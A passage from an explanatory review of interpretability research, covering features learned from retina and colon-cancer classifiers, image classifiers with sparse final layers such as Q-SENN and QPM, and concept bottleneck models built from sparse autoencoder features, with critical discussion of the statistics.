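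The second phase used heatmaps and altered photographs. The heatmaps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. Alone, this is weak evidence, because heatmaps can favour conspicuous areas, and the disc and vessels are the most conspicuous parts of a retinal photograph. The researchers also gradually changed photographs to raise the network's score for one sex. As a photograph became more "male", thick, vessel-like tubes appeared and the edge of the disc sharpened, whereas the disc faded as a photograph became more "female".

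The researchers concluded that men might have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc. From these two ideas they derived 14 measurable hypotheses, including that the disc is larger in men and that the ring of retina around it is darker.

They didn't count the pictures as evidence for any of this. They compare their approach to the early stage of science, where an observation only has to suggest something worth testing. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) similarly describes the scientific method as a search for systematic rules that experiments can validate. If a heatmap is misleading, researchers waste some effort on a false hypothesis, but the later measurements should show that it is false.

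### Nine differences shrink to five

To test the hypotheses, Delavari and colleagues outlined the disc, the fovea and the vessels in photographs that had not been used to train the network. They then measured properties such as the brightness of the ring and the number of vessel branches. They began with 100 photographs and retested the promising hypotheses on 400 others. The table gives each difference between the sexes in standard deviations.

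| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
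| Vessel coverage, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |

Every difference was smaller in the second set than in the first. Men averaged 371 nodes and women 327 in the first set, compared with 349 and 333 in the second. When researchers select the largest differences in a small sample, those differences usually shrink in later data, because chance helped make them large. If the team had stopped after 100 photographs, it would have reported that men have larger optic discs, with a p-value below 0.0001.

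(The article is inconsistent about which nine hypotheses passed the first test. Its text lists vessel coverage around the fovea, while the retest covers the whole photograph instead. This doesn't affect the five confirmed differences.)

The five measures overlap, since nodes, branches and total length all describe how extensive the same vessels are. The results for total length and coverage of the upper quarter also depend on the choice of test. The published p-values match one-tailed tests, which are defensible here because each hypothesis named a direction in advance. In two-tailed tests, these two results would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05 after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. The 500 photographs also came from only 367 patients, and the tests seem to treat photographs of the same patient as unrelated, which would make the p-values too small.

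Other research gives the darker ring some support. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that compared men's and women's retinas using standard clinical measurements, without a neural network. That work also found a colour difference around the disc, with higher green and blue intensities in women. Together, the measurements reached an AUC of 0.78, slightly above the Vancouver network's best result. The two AUCs come from different groups of patients, and Delavari and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers tried about 40 measurements on one small dataset without correcting for the number tried. Still, a network may not have been necessary to find this difference.

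No one checked whether the network uses the five features. The measurements show only that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways. The verification phase therefore protects against false claims about retinas, but not against an explanation that misdescribes the network and still leads researchers to a real difference. To find out whether the network relies on the ring, the researchers could have brightened it in a man's photograph and recorded how the output changed.

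### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. In about 15 minutes of training, they saw a short presentation that described and illustrated the features, then practised on 50 pairs, with the correct answer shown after each. Finally, they judged 100 pairs again without feedback.

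| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance before training, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. The reported effect size for the ophthalmologists was d = 2.63, the average gain divided by the spread of scores between people. Values above 0.8 usually count as large, but this one is large mainly because the participants' scores were so similar. After training, the ophthalmologists still got one pair in three wrong.

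Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long experience. Once researchers had identified and explained a simple distinguishing feature, novices performed about as well as professionals. In both cases, finding the feature seems to have been harder than learning to use it.

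If the network were given the same test and always chose the photograph with the higher "male" score, its share of correct pairs would equal its AUC, between 66 and 73 percent. Delavari and colleagues say that people's similar score is consistent with their having learned everything the team extracted from the network. However, people and the network could have similar scores while making mistakes on different pairs. Comparing their errors pair by pair would have shown whether people had learned to judge as the network does.

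It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the five features. If they were independent and normally distributed, with the differences measured in the 400 photographs, someone who combined all five perfectly would choose correctly in about 65 percent of pairs. Since three of the five largely measure the same thing, the maximum is probably nearer 62 percent. People who judged the features by eye scored 66 percent. They may have learned other cues during the 50 practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown unusually clear differences.

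The study had no group that practised with feedback but wasn't told about the features. Such a group would have helped to separate these explanations. It's also unclear why performance dropped from practice to the final test. The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may rely on feedback more than on a rule they remember. The final test followed the training directly, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts.

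### Predicting survival from tumour slides

In the cancer case, the network had to predict how patients would fare. Doctors want to know this because, after surgery for colon cancer that hasn't spread to distant organs, they have to decide which patients should have chemotherapy and for how long. Patients whose cancers are at the same stage can fare very differently.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides from thousands of patients treated in Graz, Austria. One model located the tumour, and a second took small square patches from that region and produced a risk score for the patient. The second model learned only from how long each patient had survived, with no guidance on which features to look for. For predicting death from the cancer within five years, its AUC was 0.70 and 0.69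 in two further groups of patients. In the more recent group, among patients whose cancer hadn't reached the lymph nodes, 86 percent of those it rated low-risk survived five years, compared with 57 percent of those it rated high-risk.

To explain the scores, the researchers approximated them with a weighted sum of features, much as an XNN approximates a logit. They measured success by the share of the variance in the scores that the sum explains. This share is 100 percent if the sum reproduces every score exactly, and zero if the sum does no better than giving every patient the average score.

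Nine standard clinical features, including the patient's age and how deeply the tumour had grown into the bowel wall, explained only 18 percent of the variance. The researchers then sorted the patches into 200 clusters, using a separate model that measures how similar two images are. They used the amount of each cluster in a patient's slides as a feature. All 200 features together explained 73 percent of the variance in one group of patients and 80 percent in the other. Ten selected features explained 57 and 61 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the nine clinical features.

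These percentages roughly measure faithfulness. But the researchers refitted the weights for each group of patients, so the percentages don't show how well one fixed formula would predict the scores of new patients. The clusters also came from the separate model, not from the layers of the network that produced the scores, so that network might respond to something that merely occurs alongside a cluster.

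Three pathologists described the ten selected clusters. One cluster contained mostly out-of-focus patches and was significantly associated with lower risk scores in one of the two groups of patients. Blur gives no information about a patient's biology, so the method's ability to reveal such a pattern is useful.

### Tumour cells next to fat

One cluster, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature, showed small groups of tumour cells next to fat. When they ran the network on single patches, those from this cluster scored 2.76 on average. The next-highest cluster averaged 0.97, and patches with tumour cells inside small vessels, an established warning sign, averaged 1.03. These scores are more direct evidence about what raises the network's output than the retina study has for any of its five features.

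The amount of this one feature in a patient's slides, measured by computer, also predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did. Its AUC was 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the network.

The feature still predicted survival when Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours in the same depth category. Depth, which pathologists already record, might otherwise have explained the result, since a tumour that gets through the muscle of the bowel wall meets fat on the other side.

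To test whether people could recognise the feature, they next asked five people, two of them specialists in examining tissue, to judge whether each of 200 patches showed it. Half of the patches did. The specialists were right on 87.0 and 90.5 percent of the patches, and the other three people on between 90.0 and 95.5 percent. As with the retinas, the specialists did no better than the others, though five people are too few to be sure that expertise doesn't help.

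### Two pathologists and 258 new patients

Judging a whole case, which can fill many slides, is harder than recognising the feature in a small patch. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested this on cases from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two experienced pathologists studied and discussed example patches from the earlier research, then practised on old cases from their own hospital. They then worked separately with ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and rated the feature in each case as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

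The two pathologists gave the same rating in 72 percent of cases, and they agreed on the simpler question of whether the feature was widespread in 90 percent. If each had called a random fifth of the cases widespread, they would have agreed on 68 percent by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 here. According to L'Imperio and colleagues, this is similar to or better than pathologists' agreement on the warning signs they already report. The pathologists settled their disagreements together, so the survival results are based on joint ratings, and one pathologist working alone might do worse.

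The researchers compared survival using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.55 means that, at any given time, patients with the feature are dying at a rate 55 percent higher than those without it. These are the results after adjustment for the stage of the cancer:

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against less | 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
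| Widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The first row is the main analysis, which the researchers planned in advance. Its result for deaths from the cancer isn't statistically significant, because the interval includes 1. Only 36 of the 123 deaths were from the cancer, so this estimate was bound to be imprecise.

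L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as depending on quantity, but it doesn't increase steadily with the amount. For deaths from any cause, the hazard ratio was 0.91 when the feature appeared in one place and 1.00 when it appeared in several. The risk was higher only when the feature was widespread, and it remained higher after the researchers also adjusted for age, tumour grade and other clinical features (hazard ratio 1.79).

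Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first known demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. Google helped design the study and employed several of its authors, though they had no access to the complete data.

### A marker that pathologists found on their own

At about the same time, pathologists in Germany had defined a similar marker from their own experience with slides. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland or five tumour cells at its advancing edge touch fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between.

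The two groups later compared their findings in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), using the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published. Of 175 patches with the network-derived feature, 67 percent also met the definition of SARIFA, including all 25 of the most typical ones, while none of the 125 patches without the feature did. Patches with the feature but not SARIFA often had a little tissue or inflammation between the tumour and the fat.

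This small difference may matter. Among 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from a public collection, 45 had tumour cells close to fat but not touching it. Overall survival was shorter for those patients than for the rest, but not significantly (p = 0.22). Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact worsens the outlook and proximity doesn't, though the sample was small and proximity alone might still have some effect. If they are right, the cluster only approximated the feature that matters. The clustering grouped patches by overall visual similarity, and a thin strip of tissue between the tumour and the fat changes very little in a patch that contains hundreds of cells.

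Evidence for the human definition has since grown. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled the results of earlier studies. SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95 percent confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01; 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68; 4,545 patients). The results were consistent across hospitals and countries. However, some of the marker's originators carried out the analysis, and there were too few studies to test for publication bias. The analysis pooled only SARIFA ratings, so it supports the network-derived feature only as far as the two overlap.

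Other networks' predictions have also been linked to fat. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) used a network to predict whether colorectal cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The feature most strongly associated with spread consisted of fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, another network gave higher risk scores to tumours with either SARIFA or the adipose feature. However, Reitsam and colleagues mention a recent model whose predictions seemed to depend mainly on connective tissue.

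SARIFA weakens the claim that pathologists learned something only a network could have found. But it also provides a check that the retina study lacks for most of its features, because two groups found nearly the same pattern, one starting from a network's scores and the other from experience at the microscope.

### Tests that don't depend on the network

Both cases avoid the main weaknesses of the gull study because people took the tests without heatmaps or scores, and the researchers checked their answers against each patient's sex or survival.

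The cancer study used more demanding test data, because its new patients came from a different hospital and country from those whose slides had trained the network. The retina study tested its hypotheses on new photographs, but they came from the same Vancouver hospital as some of the training photographs. Its datasets also didn't record ethnicity. The colour of the retina varies with ethnicity, so if the men and women in the sample differed in ethnicity, the darker ring might partly reflect that. A later study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), matched the two sexes for age, ethnicity and severity of disease.

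The retina study measured what people could do before and after training. In the cancer study, the two pathologists weren't asked to estimate patients' risk without the feature, so the study can't show how much the feature would improve their own predictions.

All the survival results are retrospective, meaning they come from patients whose treatment was already over. Differences in treatment may account for some of the differences in survival. Even a feature that reliably predicts death helps patients only if doctors can use it to choose better treatment, and testing that would require following new patients. The 2026 meta-analysis still lists prospective validation as future work.

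### What people can put into words

In both cases, people decided which of the network's possible features to pursue. The retina researchers proposed only what they noticed in the pictures. Korot and colleagues had evidence that the fovea matters, and other researchers had pointed to the macula, the area around it, but the macula didn't become one of the main themes in Vancouver. Delavari and colleagues accept that this step is subjective, and argue that all natural science begins with subjective observations. That is a fair defence of the five differences they confirmed, but it doesn't help with features that nobody noticed, because the later tests only check hypotheses that someone has already proposed.

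The colon researchers could rank all 200 clusters by how strongly each was linked to the network's scores, so they relied less on what they happened to notice. They could also estimate how much they had missed, since all the clusters together left between 20 and 27 percent of the variance in the scores unexplained.

The gap between trained people and networks is much larger for the retina. Trained people choose correctly in 66 percent of pairs, while the network by Poplin and colleagues would do so in about 97 percent. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive, even with heatmaps and quantitative analysis. There may be clear differences that no one has yet thought to measure. Or the network may combine a very large number of tiny variations in brightness, as Korot and colleagues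 suspect. In that case, no short list of visible features would bring people close to its accuracy.

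## Image classifiers with a sparse final layer

People may never match a retina classifier by using a short list of visible features. It is easier to test how few features the network itself needs. The simplest way is to keep a trained network's features and refit only its last layer, so that each class uses only a few features. The refitted layer makes the predictions, so its weights show exactly how the features produce a decision.

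### From 2,048 features to about 20

Keeping only the ten largest weights per class in ResNet-50 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 74 to 58 percent. Wong and colleagues lost much less by fitting new weights with the elastic net, a standard statistical method. If x_1 to x_m are the features, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and y is the target, the elastic net finds the weights β_1 to β_m and the constant β_0 that minimise

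mean of ½(β_0 + β_1 x_1 + … + β_m x_m − y)² + λ[α(|β_1| + … + |β_m|) + ½(1 − α)(β_1² + … + β_m²)].

The first term is the prediction error or, for classification, a loss that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the true class. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the relative weight of its two parts.

The part with absolute values is the same L1 penalty that sparse autoencoders use, applied to weights instead of activations. It produces exact zeros because each training step moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.05 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A weight stays nonzero only if its feature reduces the error enough to offset this shrinkage. The squared part makes the layer use strongly correlated features together.

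Wong and colleagues solve the problem for 100 values of λ. The largest value sets every weight to zero, and the smallest, which is a thousandth of the largest, gives a much denser layer. To choose one of the resulting layers, they set aside a tenth of the training data and take the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that data is within 5 percent of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and a stricter one would give a more accurate layer with more features.

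| Task | All features | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.1% | 73.5% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 77.1% |

On ImageNet, the sparse layer uses 20 to 30 features per class, compared with 2,048 for the dense layer, and is 1.8 percentage points less accurate. The text classifiers are versions of the language model BERT. The one for toxic comments needs fewer than ten features per class. For insults, the sparse layer is more accurate than the dense one.

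Most of the sparse ImageNet layer's accuracy comes from a few features per class. The layer reaches 70 percent accuracy with only the ten largest weights per class, and drops to 11 percent without them. The dense layer reached 55 percent without its ten largest weights per class.

Accuracy falls steeply when each class uses far fewer features. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) used the same method to limit a ResNet-50 to about five features per class, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76 to 58 percent. A newer set of ResNet-50 weights reached 66 percent with an average of only 1.1 features per class, but its features had already become detectors for whole classes. Saying "this is a quill because the quill feature is active" explains no more than an XNN that copies the logit.

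### Guessing the model's choice

Wong and colleagues found that the shorter rule also helps people predict the classifier's output. Online workers saw five features from the dense or the sparse layer, each illustrated by a synthetic picture designed to activate it, and tried to pick the photograph that the network would score highest for a class. They were right 36 percent of the time with features from the dense layer and 63 percent with features from the sparse layer, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

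The workers couldn't have got this result by recognising the object, because they didn't know which class they were looking for. Some of the correct photographs didn't belong to the class. With the sparse layer, workers still picked 57 percent of those photographs, compared with 31 percent with the dense layer.

The sparse layer in this test used an average of 39 features per class, so the five shown to workers were about an eighth of the total. Five features from a dense layer probably account for much less of the decision, which may explain much of the difference. The network had also been trained on images altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training. This tends to make the synthetic pictures easier to interpret, but it also lowers accuracy, and this sparse layer classified only 58 percent of test images correctly. The 63 percent result may not hold for an ordinary ResNet-50.

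For the class "quill", the sparse layer's features seemed to include a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. A bottle isn't part of a quill, so even a readable rule can rely on the wrong things, though a person can notice this by reading the rule.

### Getting the label right or copying the logit

These results don't contradict the lasso experiment by Qi and colleagues, which needed 232 units to match a bird species' logit to within about 1. The lasso had to reproduce the logit's value, while a refitted layer only has to give the right class the highest score. If the original network gives three species logits of 12, 10 and 3, and a refitted layer gives them 5, 4 and 1, both choose the first species even though the scores differ by 7, 6 and 2.

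Wong and colleagues also took their features from a different layer, the one just before the logits, where each logit is exactly a weighted sum of the features. The lasso's features came from VGG19's first fully connected layer. More layers follow that one, so even a weighted sum of all 4,096 units might not have matched the logit.

A final layer refitted to the labels is a new classifier that shares the original's features. Two classifiers with accuracies of 74 and 72 percent can disagree on many photographs, so the sparse layer doesn't necessarily explain the original's predictions. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) uses a form of the lasso to pick a few internal filters that predict each class's true label, then shows heatmaps of those filters to explain the network's prediction. This earlier method has the same problem, because a filter can predict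 the label well even if the network gives it little weight.

Some findings from the sparse version do hold for the original classifier. Wong and colleagues studied a comment classifier that its developers had trained not to treat words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. Using the sparse layer, they found that the classifier now treated these words as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences made the sparse version label them non-toxic 74 percent of the time. The original classifier did so 62 percent of the time, so it had the same flaw to a lesser degree.

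### Retraining the features to fit a short rule

Refitting only the last layer does not change the features. A group at Leibniz University Hannover reduces the number of features to five per class by also retraining the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to the sparse last layer.

Q-SENN first trains an ordinary network with an extra loss that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. It then keeps 50 of the 2,048 features and fits a sparse final layer to them. Each weight in this layer becomes +1, 0 or −1, times a constant that is the same for all classes. Each class has five nonzero weights on average. Q-SENN then retrains the network with these weights fixed, and repeats the fitting and retraining several times. Because there are fewer features than classes, the classes have to share features, so a feature can't simply detect one class.

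QPM (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, in which each class's score is the sum of exactly five features, each with a weight of 1. An optimisation program chooses the 50 features and assigns them to classes. It favours features that correlate with their classes, differ from one another and respond to small regions, and it doesn't allow two classes to have the same five.

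*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also requires many pairs of similar classes to share four of their five features, with at least 100 such pairs for 200 bird species. The table compares these models with a dense ResNet-50 and with refitting alone.

| Final layer | Features per class | Birds: accuracy | Birds: gap | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 86.6% | – | 76.1% | – |
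| Refitted only | about 5 | 78.0% | 8.6 | 58.0% | 18.1 |
| Q-SENN | 5 on average | 84.7% | 1.9 | 74.3% | 1.8 |
| QPM | 5 | 85.1% | 1.5 | 74.2% | 1.9 |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 85.3% | 1.3 | 75.3% | 0.8 |

Most of the loss from refitting alone therefore came from using features the network had learned for a dense layer. The bird scores of QPM and CHiQPM are too close to rank, since QPM's varied by about 0.3 points between training runs. The ImageNet gaps may be slightly too small, because the dense network was a standard pretrained one, while the retrained models made additional passes through the training data (40 for QPM and 70 for Q-SENN).

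The total number of features also affects accuracy. With 202 features instead of 50, but still five per class, Q-SENN reached 86.4 percent on birds, almost the same as the dense network. However, each feature is then used for about five species instead of 20, which makes it less general.

The readable classifier, Q-SENN, was far more accurate than the opaque dense network on one dataset, TravelingBirds. Each species in it appears against one kind of background in the training photographs and against random backgrounds in the test photographs. Q-SENN classified 67 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 39 percent for the dense network. Refitting alone gave 36 percent, so a short rule did not help when the features already depended on the background. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a model with so few features lacks the capacity to learn every misleading correlation.

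The approach also works when the original network is left unchanged. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) adds a small trainable network and a QPM layer on top of DINOv2. This combination was more accurate than a linear probe, which is a single dense layer trained on DINOv2's output. However, the probe didn't include the small trainable network, so the comparison doesn't show that sparsity itself improved accuracy.

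These accuracy figures don't measure whether people understand the models. The group chose five features based on research into how many items people can consider at once, and it evaluated QPM and CHiQPM with automatic scores. The Q-SENN article acknowledges that measuring interpretability requires experiments with people. The 63 percent result can't replace such an experiment because it comes from a layer with many more features per class and no retraining.

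### Telling two cowbirds apart

The Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird are similar dark birds, but the Bronzed Cowbird has a red eye. In one QPM, the two species share four features, and the Bronzed Cowbird's fifth feature responds to the red eye.

Suppose that on a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the shared features have activations of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0, the red-eye feature 2.5, and the Shiny Cowbird's own fifth feature 0.4. Every weight is 1, so the scores are

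Bronzed Cowbird: 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 2.5 = 8.0

Shiny Cowbird: 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 5.9.

The shared features add 5.5 to both scores, so only the fifth features decide between the two species. If a branch hides the eye and the red-eye feature drops to 0.2, the Bronzed Cowbird's score falls to 5.7 and the model picks the wrong species. The real model made this kind of mistake on photographs where the red eye wasn't visible. Similarly, a QPM that told Dobermanns from Rottweilers by their heads could confuse the two when the head was hidden.

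A person who knows the rule can predict such errors, which is what simulatability requires. Separate XNNs for the two cowbirds would show the difference less directly, because the two networks share no x-features.

### One feature, several meanings

A short rule is still hard to understand if each of its features responds to several unrelated things. Sharing features across classes makes this more likely. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, five features per class and 50 features in total, each feature serves 100 classes on average, and those 100 classes probably don't always have one visible property in common.

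The name "red eye" fits the red-eye feature when comparing the two cowbirds but is misleading elsewhere. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the feature's activation with the bird attributes that people had marked in the photographs. For the two cowbirds, a visible red eye raised the activation by almost four times the feature's average. Across all 200 species, the feature was far less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things. The researchers suspect that QPM features in general have one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset, but their evidence comes from this one feature, and they describe it as anecdotal.

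*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits such features after training. For each image that activates a feature, the method records which of the network's ReLUs are on. It compresses each pattern into a single number and clusters the numbers, using a statistical criterion to choose how many clusters to form. Each cluster becomes a separate concept, and a class keeps only the concepts that occur in its own images. In one QPM, the Western Gull, one of the four species in the gull study, had five features, and each also responded to a concept that the method did not assign to that species.

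To check the splits, the researchers trained models on a mixture of bird and car photographs. The method separated birds from cars perfectly in every feature that had responded to both. This is an easy test because birds and cars look very different.

For ordinary datasets, they used conformal prediction, in which a classifier lists enough candidate classes to include the right one at a guaranteed rate. A feature that responds to the wrong concept raises the scores of unlikely classes, which makes the lists longer. On ImageNet, with an 88 percent guarantee, the split model's lists were on average 66 percent as long as the original QPM's. Splitting evidently removes many unwanted activations, but shorter lists don't show that people can recognise the remaining concepts.

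## Image classifiers that decide from sparse autoencoder features

MonoQPM splits a feature's meanings only after training, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to find features that each have one meaning from the start. Since 2024, several groups have used sparse autoencoder features to build readable image classifiers. Most of these classifiers are concept bottlenecks, which classify an image using only a list of concept values.

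### What a concept used to cost

Koh and colleagues introduced the term "concept bottleneck model" in 2020 and trained their models on datasets that people had labelled with concepts. One part of the network learns to predict the concepts from the image, and a final layer learns to predict the class from the concepts. People have to choose the concepts beforehand and then label the images. For 100 concepts, labelling the roughly 6,000 training photographs in the bird dataset CUB would take about 600,000 yes-or-no judgements.

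Later researchers had a language model list the concepts. This takes little work, but the model has no information about which concepts appear in the images or which ones the image network can detect. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that such lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". On bird photographs, detectors for concepts from a language model reached an average AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.90 for concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Guessing gives 0.5. Different programs had labelled the images for the two sets of concepts, which may explain some of the difference.

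### Discover, name, classify

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual order by first looking for concepts that a network already detects and then naming them. They used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length, and training makes a picture's vector point in a similar direction to its caption's.

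The first step is to train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. It needs no class or concept labels.

Next, the researchers named the features automatically. Each feature's direction is its column in the decoder. Because the autoencoder reconstructs CLIP's image vectors, these directions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. The researchers computed text vectors for the 20,000 most common English words and gave each feature the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction.

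Suppose a feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the vocabulary has only two words, "stripes" at (1, 0) and "zebra" at (0.8, 0.6). The feature's cosine similarities to these words are 0.6 and 0.96, so the method names it "zebra". If the feature also responds to striped shirts, that name is too narrow, but the method can only use words in its vocabulary.

Finally, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the feature activations, with an L1 penalty to keep most of its weights at zero. The autoencoder stays fixed, so the same named features can be used for any number of classification tasks. In one example, features named "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" are strongly active, and the classifier predicts "ball pit".

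The opaque baseline is a linear probe, a single layer trained on CLIP's full vector. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the probe classified 80.2 percent of ImageNet images correctly and the bottleneck 79.5 percent. On Places365, both scored 55.1 percent. The bottleneck trailed the probe by at most 2.8 percentage points, on a set of small images in 100 categories with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

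### How good the names are

Rao and colleagues asked people whether the images that most activated a feature had something in common, and whether the feature's name described what they shared. Features whose directions lay close to a word did well on both. People often could not identify a consistent meaning for features far from every word.

The choice of vocabulary also affects how features are named. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two terms to the vocabulary, each feature received the right name. When they instead removed "bridge", the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds.

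Concept names can still be accurate enough to be useful. A bottleneck with five concepts per class was trained to separate landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. Its accuracy was 82.8 percent on test photographs with mixed backgrounds. Keeping only the concepts whose names referred to birds raised this to 89.4 percent, while removing those concepts instead lowered it to 60.8 percent. A person could therefore use the names to correct much of the classifier's reliance on the background.

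The same research group later developed *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which works on small image patches instead of whole images. CFM also records which features occur together. If "turtle" is nearly always active on patches where "turtle shell" is active, CFM treats "turtle" as the more general concept and uses this relationship to choose better names. With whole images, such a rule could wrongly connect "cow" with "field". The researchers report that CFM classifies about as well as opaque models.

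### Bottlenecks for an existing network

Matching features to words in this way works only if the network maps images and text into the same space, as CLIP does. De Santis and colleagues wanted a method for any image classifier. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's own features. They then show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten pictures that activate a feature and ten that don't, and it proposes a name for the feature.

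The name given to a feature is a guess and may not fit it, so GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images per concept by whether the named concept is present. A new layer then learns to predict those labels. The final classifier uses this layer and discards the autoencoder, which was needed only to suggest concepts. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

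The finished rules are easy to inspect. For example, the classifier separates modems from radios mainly by indicator lights and control knobs. It misdiagnosed one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder to find candidate concepts and a language model to describe them. The language model gives low scores to descriptions of things that aren't visible in a picture and to descriptions of only the background. An algorithm then picks concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the reconstruction of CLIP's image vectors from the concepts' text vectors.

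To classify a picture, the system approximates its CLIP vector as a weighted sum of a limited number of these text vectors. It then applies a linear classifier to this sum, discarding the part of the CLIP vector that the sum doesn't reproduce. Across 11 datasets, the system's average accuracy was 87.0 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for a linear probe. On ImageNet, it did slightly better than the probe.

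A sparse autoencoder may lack a concept its user cares about. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined 65,536 features from one of the larger CLIP models. The features covered 96 percent of a list of about 1,200 basic visual concepts, but only 73 and 55 percent of two longer lists related to ImageNet. Only 19 percent of the features scored above average both for matching a concept and for steering, where steering means activating a feature to make a connected language model mention the concept.

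Kulkarni and colleagues remove the least useful features and add a small layer trained on concepts the user specifies. This raised their interpretability score by 32 percent and their steering score by 14.5 percent. They tested the system on describing and generating images, and neither task measures an accuracy gap for classification.

### Building sparsity into training

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains the features and the classifier together by giving the autoencoder the class labels. The system learns to rebuild CLIP's vectors and also learns a table of which classes each feature counts towards, with an average of 40 classes per feature. A class's score is the share of active features that count towards it, so no separate classifier is needed. For example, if eight features are active, and six count towards "Siamese cat" and three towards "pit bull terrier", the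 scores are 0.75 and 0.375.

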